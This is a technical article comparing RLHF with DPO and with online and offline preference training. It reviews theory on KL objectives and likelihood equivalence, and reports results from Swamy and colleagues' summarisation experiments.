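The KL penalty changes the best policy to q, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward, and training amounts to reducing KL(π ‖ q). Korbak and colleagues divide this into two tasks: choosing a target distribution, and getting a model to sample from it. The target doesn't have to come from a learned reward. For a chatbot that must never swear, it could be the reference model with every response that contains a swear word removed. If 20% of responses contain one, removing them makes each remaining response 1.25 times as probable.

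The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence affects how a trainer can reduce it. KL(π ‖ q) averages over samples from the policy π, so reducing it usually takes a policy gradient. KL(q ‖ π) averages over samples from the target q, so a trainer who could sample from q could reduce it with ordinary supervised training on those samples and would not need reinforcement learning.

Rejection sampling is one way to do this. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the practical approximations. The software draws a response from the reference model and keeps it with probability exp((r − m)/β), where m is the highest possible reward. In the three-response example at β = 1, it keeps every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As. It keeps about 38% of the samples overall, and 53% of those are C, as in q. At β = 0.1, it keeps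 a response whose reward is 2 below the maximum only about twice in a billion draws. If nearly all the reference model's responses score that low, it keeps almost no samples. Sampling from the current policy is more practical, because the policy moves towards q as it trains.

The two divergences also lead to different compromises when a policy can't match its target. Suppose q is half "New York" and half "Los Angeles", and a weak model can't make the second word depend on the first. KL(q ‖ π) is lowest when the model picks each word at random from its two options, so half its output is "New Angeles" or "Los York". KL(π ‖ q) is lowest when the model always writes the same one of the two cities. A large language model could match q in this example, but the same trade-off applies wherever it doesn't match q.

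Generative distributional control matches a distribution by reducing KL(q ‖ π), without maximising reward. Korbak and colleagues cite it as performing comparably to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Since maximising reward without matching a distribution fails, they conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches the distribution.

The first half of that argument needs qualifying. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. At the same distance, the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the true reward. This suggests that RLHF can work without bringing the policy close to q, although stopping early also limits the KL and so isn't pure reward maximisation. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account gives little help in choosing settings such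 as β. The account concerns only the goal of training, so a developer who accepts it can still use PPO to reach that goal.

### No new human information

*RLHF without RL* (Panchenko, ICLR Blogposts 2024) makes the second argument, which concerns where the information in RLHF comes from. A robot learns about the world by trying actions, whereas in RLHF the policy writes the text and the score comes from a reward model that the developer fitted to earlier comparisons. Only those comparisons contain information the original model lacked, and the developer adds no more while the policy trains. Panchenko concludes that supervised learning and reinforcement learning are equivalent here in terms of information, and that this makes DPO's success less surprising.

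Panchenko found the original DPO experiments too small to be convincing, but pointed to larger models such as Tülu 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers reported that DPO training was stable at that size and improved chat benchmarks considerably. DPO also made the answers longer and hurt performance in languages other than English, perhaps because most of the training data was in English. Panchenko would keep reinforcement learning for tasks such as tool use and robotics, where an environment supplies new information.

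The argument assumes that people give no further judgements. Ziegler's team kept collecting labels while the policy was learning, which added new information. Zhao and colleagues analyse this case, treating each response as the single action in a contextual bandit problem. They work out how many judgements a learner needs to come within ε of the best possible value of the KL-penalised objective. For small ε, the number grows as 1/ε, whereas earlier analyses gave 1/ε². Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many judgements, rather than a hundred times as many.

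Their bound also depends on D, a measure of how poorly the reference model covers the responses that matter. Offline bounds often multiply the number of judgements by such a factor. With Zhao and colleagues' two-stage sampling scheme, D no longer affects the bound once ε falls below roughly β/D², which is 0.004 for β = 0.1 and D = 5. The proof assumes that the trainer can compute the best policy for any reward model, so the bound measures only the number of judgements needed, not the difficulty of training.

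That difficulty is the main weakness of the information argument. A chess program that knows the rules gains no information by playing against itself, but it still gets better. The comparisons may have consequences that direct training misses, and sampling from a policy and scoring the samples might help in the same way, by working them out.

### The same optimum by two routes

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make the information argument precise and test it. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing data cannot add information about its source. Fitting a reward model can therefore lose some of the information in the comparisons, but it can't add any.

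They compare two routes from comparisons to a policy. The direct route puts the policy's log-probability for each response into the Bradley-Terry loss as its score. The two-stage route fits a reward model with the same loss, then looks for the policy with the highest sum of average reward and entropy. Entropy is the average of −log π, which is larger for a more varied policy, and here it takes the place of the KL penalty. The main theorem states that both routes give the same policy under three assumptions:

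- The reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the policy's log-probabilities.
- Both stages find the exact optimum.
- There is no reference model, and β is 1.

The proof is that both routes minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they find the same scores. Suppose the direct route gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reward model then gives them the logarithms of those probabilities, −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. The reinforcement learning stage only undoes the logarithm, because the best policy for those rewards takes the exponential of each and normalises, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

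A second theorem adds a reference model, which turns the direct route into DPO. It also assumes that the network can represent the best possible policy for the DPO loss and for the version without a reference model. Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons there are or which responses they cover.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for SPIN, a method that learns from demonstrations by treating each human answer as preferred and a sample from the model as rejected. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because the terms from the model's own samples average to zero, as a baseline term does in a policy gradient.

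The assumption that the two kinds of model can represent the same scores is reasonable, since in principle an implicit reward can express any preference that a scalar head can. The assumption that training finds the optimum is a bigger simplification, because a limited set of comparisons usually leaves many scoring functions that fit equally well but score new responses differently. Both kinds of training have the same set of best solutions, but the theorem doesn't establish which one each will find.

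### Online training still wins

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on OpenAI's Reddit summaries. Offline DPO and a reward model with a scalar head started from the same supervised checkpoint and used the same roughly 93,000 comparisons. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. The loss and its settings were the same as in offline DPO, so only the training pairs differed.

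This was a mild form of online training, because the team drew all the samples before training began and never scored text from the updated policy. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60–40 split in probability between two words into 98–2, so many of the 25 summaries were probably similar.

GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won, averaged over three training seeds, as reported in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

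| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the same number of training steps from the supervised model, online DPO's win rate is 6.4 points higher at the smaller size and 5.9 points higher at the larger. The smaller model also gains 7.1 points when its second pass uses new samples instead of the old comparisons. With 600 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so these gaps are probably real, but the difference between 59.4 and 60.8 could be noise.

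GPT-4o's judgments might have happened to favour the online policies. To check, Swamy and colleagues calculated the objective that both routes share, which combines the likelihood of the comparisons with the KL penalty. A round of online DPO also improved this objective, so offline DPO hadn't reached the optimum that the theorem assumes.

They also repeated the comparison on smaller fractions of the data and found a steady gap of 10–12 points. It isn't clear why this is larger than the gap of about 6 points in the main results.

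### Testing the explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded in a 2024 study that feedback is more useful on text the policy is likely to write. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model's labels on such text contain no new information, and that one could in theory compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling. But that computation would have to cover every possible response, so labeling such text may still help in practice.

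Song and colleagues offered a more specific explanation the same year. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, but offline DPO uses only the responses in its dataset, so the policy can drift towards text that the dataset doesn't cover. Swamy and colleagues reply that adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the gap completely, and that a variant of DPO with no reference model does well on several benchmarks. They also note that their offline and online runs use the same penalty. This last point is weak because Song's explanation depends on which text the penalty is applied to, and the online runs apply it to the policy's own text.

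Extra samples might instead make the optimisation easier, even if they are redundant. A Sudoku with more squares filled in is quicker to solve, although the original clues already determined the answer. In a test of this, adding prompts from the supervised dataset nearly tripled the data for online DPO but raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. This is good evidence against a benefit that keeps growing with more samples, but the original samples could already have provided most of the benefit.

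Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data, such as OpenAI's comparisons, which include summaries from many policies. Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset by sampling two summaries per post from the supervised model and asking GPT-4o to pick the better one. Offline DPO on these pairs won 56.8% of comparisons, online DPO from the supervised model won 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline model won 65.2%. They emphasise the last figure because it shows that online training still helps when the data is narrow.

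With equal training, however, the online advantage in this experiment is only 2.0 points, compared with 6.4 on the original data. The offline pairs here came from the starting policy, so part of the original gap may have come from training on other models' text. The 65.2% policy had trained twice as long as the offline one, and the paper gives no result for a second offline pass on these pairs. GPT-4o supplied the labels here as well as judging the final summaries, so the two experiments aren't perfectly comparable.

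The last explanation is that scalar reward models generalise better than models that score a response by summing its token log-probabilities. The next table shows the likelihood each kind of model assigned to held-out human choices, where 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Sum of token log-probabilities, no reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
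| Scalar head | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The three kinds of model ranked in the same order when the team used them to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. But the team trained the scalar models with ten times the learning rate and half the batch size of the others, which could account for some of the difference. Razin and colleagues matched the learning rates and still found scalar heads more accurate on familiar kinds of prompt, so the ranking is probably right. Swamy and colleagues also accept the ranking, but say it doesn't explain why one formula for the reward should be easier to learn than another.

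### Judging may be simpler than writing

Their own answer is that checking a response is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check whether a route reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction at every point. Comparisons in which a few successful routes beat all others might be enough to teach the reward model this rule, but they would give the policy little guidance at points those routes never visit.

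Text can have the same structure. *From r to Q* showed that a good next-token probability has to reflect how well the response is likely to turn out from there, whereas a scalar head scores only the finished text. One can calculate rewards from a policy's log-probabilities, but finding the policy that matches a given reward function takes a large search. Swamy and colleagues therefore argue that DPO has to learn the policy, which is harder to learn than the reward function even though the two are mathematically equivalent.

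Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. So the first stage of RLHF probably finds a fairly simple reward function, and the second finds a policy that is best for it. RLHF therefore searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward function, while offline DPO searches all the policies the network can represent. With limited data, a larger set contains more policies that fit the comparisons by chance. The version of the paper published in 2026 describes the advantage of searching the smaller set as needing less data.

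A third theorem states that if the second stage works perfectly, two-stage training gives the same result as direct training restricted to policies that are best for simple rewards. The only obvious way to impose that restriction is to fit a reward model first and then optimise against it.

The team found that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size, and took this as evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. The result is suggestive, but noisy labels could also have kept the larger reward model from doing better. In Huang's replication of OpenAI's pipeline, reward models' held-out accuracy did rise with size.

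If the account is right, online training should also stop helping when judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tried to create this condition in two ways, using the 1.4-billion-parameter model. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which need almost no planning. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%, a much smaller gain than before.

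Then they replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden human-written one. To score summaries perfectly, a model would have to learn the hidden summary for every post, and it could then generate that summary directly. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO 0.352 and a second offline pass 0.358.

Both predictions came true, but other explanations predict some of the same results. Song's coverage explanation also implies a smaller gap for two-word summaries, because there are far fewer possible ones and a fixed dataset covers more of what the policy might write. Coverage explains the ROUGE-L result less well. The pairs came from the supervised model's own samples both in that experiment and in the one with GPT-4o's labels, but an extra online round helped only with GPT-4o's labels. This difference supports Swamy's account, though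 it may only mean that the ROUGE-L reward model was inaccurate.

The account is also hard to refute by varying the amount of data. It implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited comparisons, but it is also consistent with a gap that stays constant as a finite dataset grows, if the reward models become more complicated too.

Razin and colleagues challenge one step in Swamy's explanation of why scalar heads do better on held-out pairs. In their experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, implicit reward models judged routes almost perfectly but couldn't write a valid one, so a model can judge responses well without being able to write good ones.

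The Hamiltonian cycle result is consistent with the claim about policies and in one way supports it. Those models had fitted the comparisons without becoming useful policies, which is how Swamy and colleagues think offline training goes wrong. An online method would help only if the policy sometimes wrote a valid route that the reward model could score highly. Language models can usually write a decent summary in at least some attempts, so summarisation suits online training better than finding Hamiltonian cycles does.

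### Samples, reward models and optimisers

People often describe these results as a contest between DPO and reinforcement learning, but the methods differ in three separate ways.

| Training | Fresh samples from the policy | Separate reward model | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | No | No |
| DPO on samples ranked by its own implicit reward | Yes | No | No |
| Supervised training on the best of several samples | Yes | Yes | No |
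| Online DPO, as in Swamy's experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| PPO or RLOO in RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO on checkable answers | Yes | No, a program checks | Yes |

Comparing offline DPO with PPO changes all three at once. Xu and colleagues made such a comparison in 2024, as did Ahmadian and colleagues, who found that RLOO beat DPO. Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons from that year, all of which favoured online methods. Those results support the three changes combined, but don't show how much the policy gradient contributes.

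In Swamy's main experiment, online runs with fresh samples and a separate reward model beat offline DPO by about 6 points without using a policy gradient. The experiment doesn't show how much the samples and the reward model each contribute, because the online runs have both. Other results in the paper partly separate the two. When the offline pairs also came from the starting policy, including the reward model and its 25 ranked samples added about 2 points. Ranking a DPO policy's samples by its own implicit reward also improved its win rate, though ranking them with a scalar reward model improved it more. Fresh samples and a separate reward model therefore both seem to matter, at least for summaries.

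A study summarised by the training site DAIR.AI in *Reinforcement Learning* found that DPO and GRPO performed very similarly when both trained online. It also found that the sampling model doesn't need to match the latest policy at every step, and that updating it less often can save computation with little loss in performance. This fits Swamy's experiment, in which a single batch of samples was enough for a clear gain.

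Theorists haven't settled how close offline methods can get to the best policy for online RLHF. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, from 2025, cites earlier work showing that the offline methods it studies can't reach that policy in general, so it measures them against a weaker standard. For DPO, that standard is the best KL-penalised policy if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Swamy's equivalence theorems make the same assumption about choices, so the two results are compatible.

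Online DPO also uses less of the reward model's output than a policy gradient does. If the best of 25 summaries scores 3.0 and the worst 2.9, DPO receives the same pair as if they had scored 3.0 and −5.0. So the arbitrary scale of the scores doesn't matter, and the variance of the rewards can't explain the online advantage in Swamy's experiment. But a nearly meaningless difference counts as much as a large one unless the trainer filters out close pairs.
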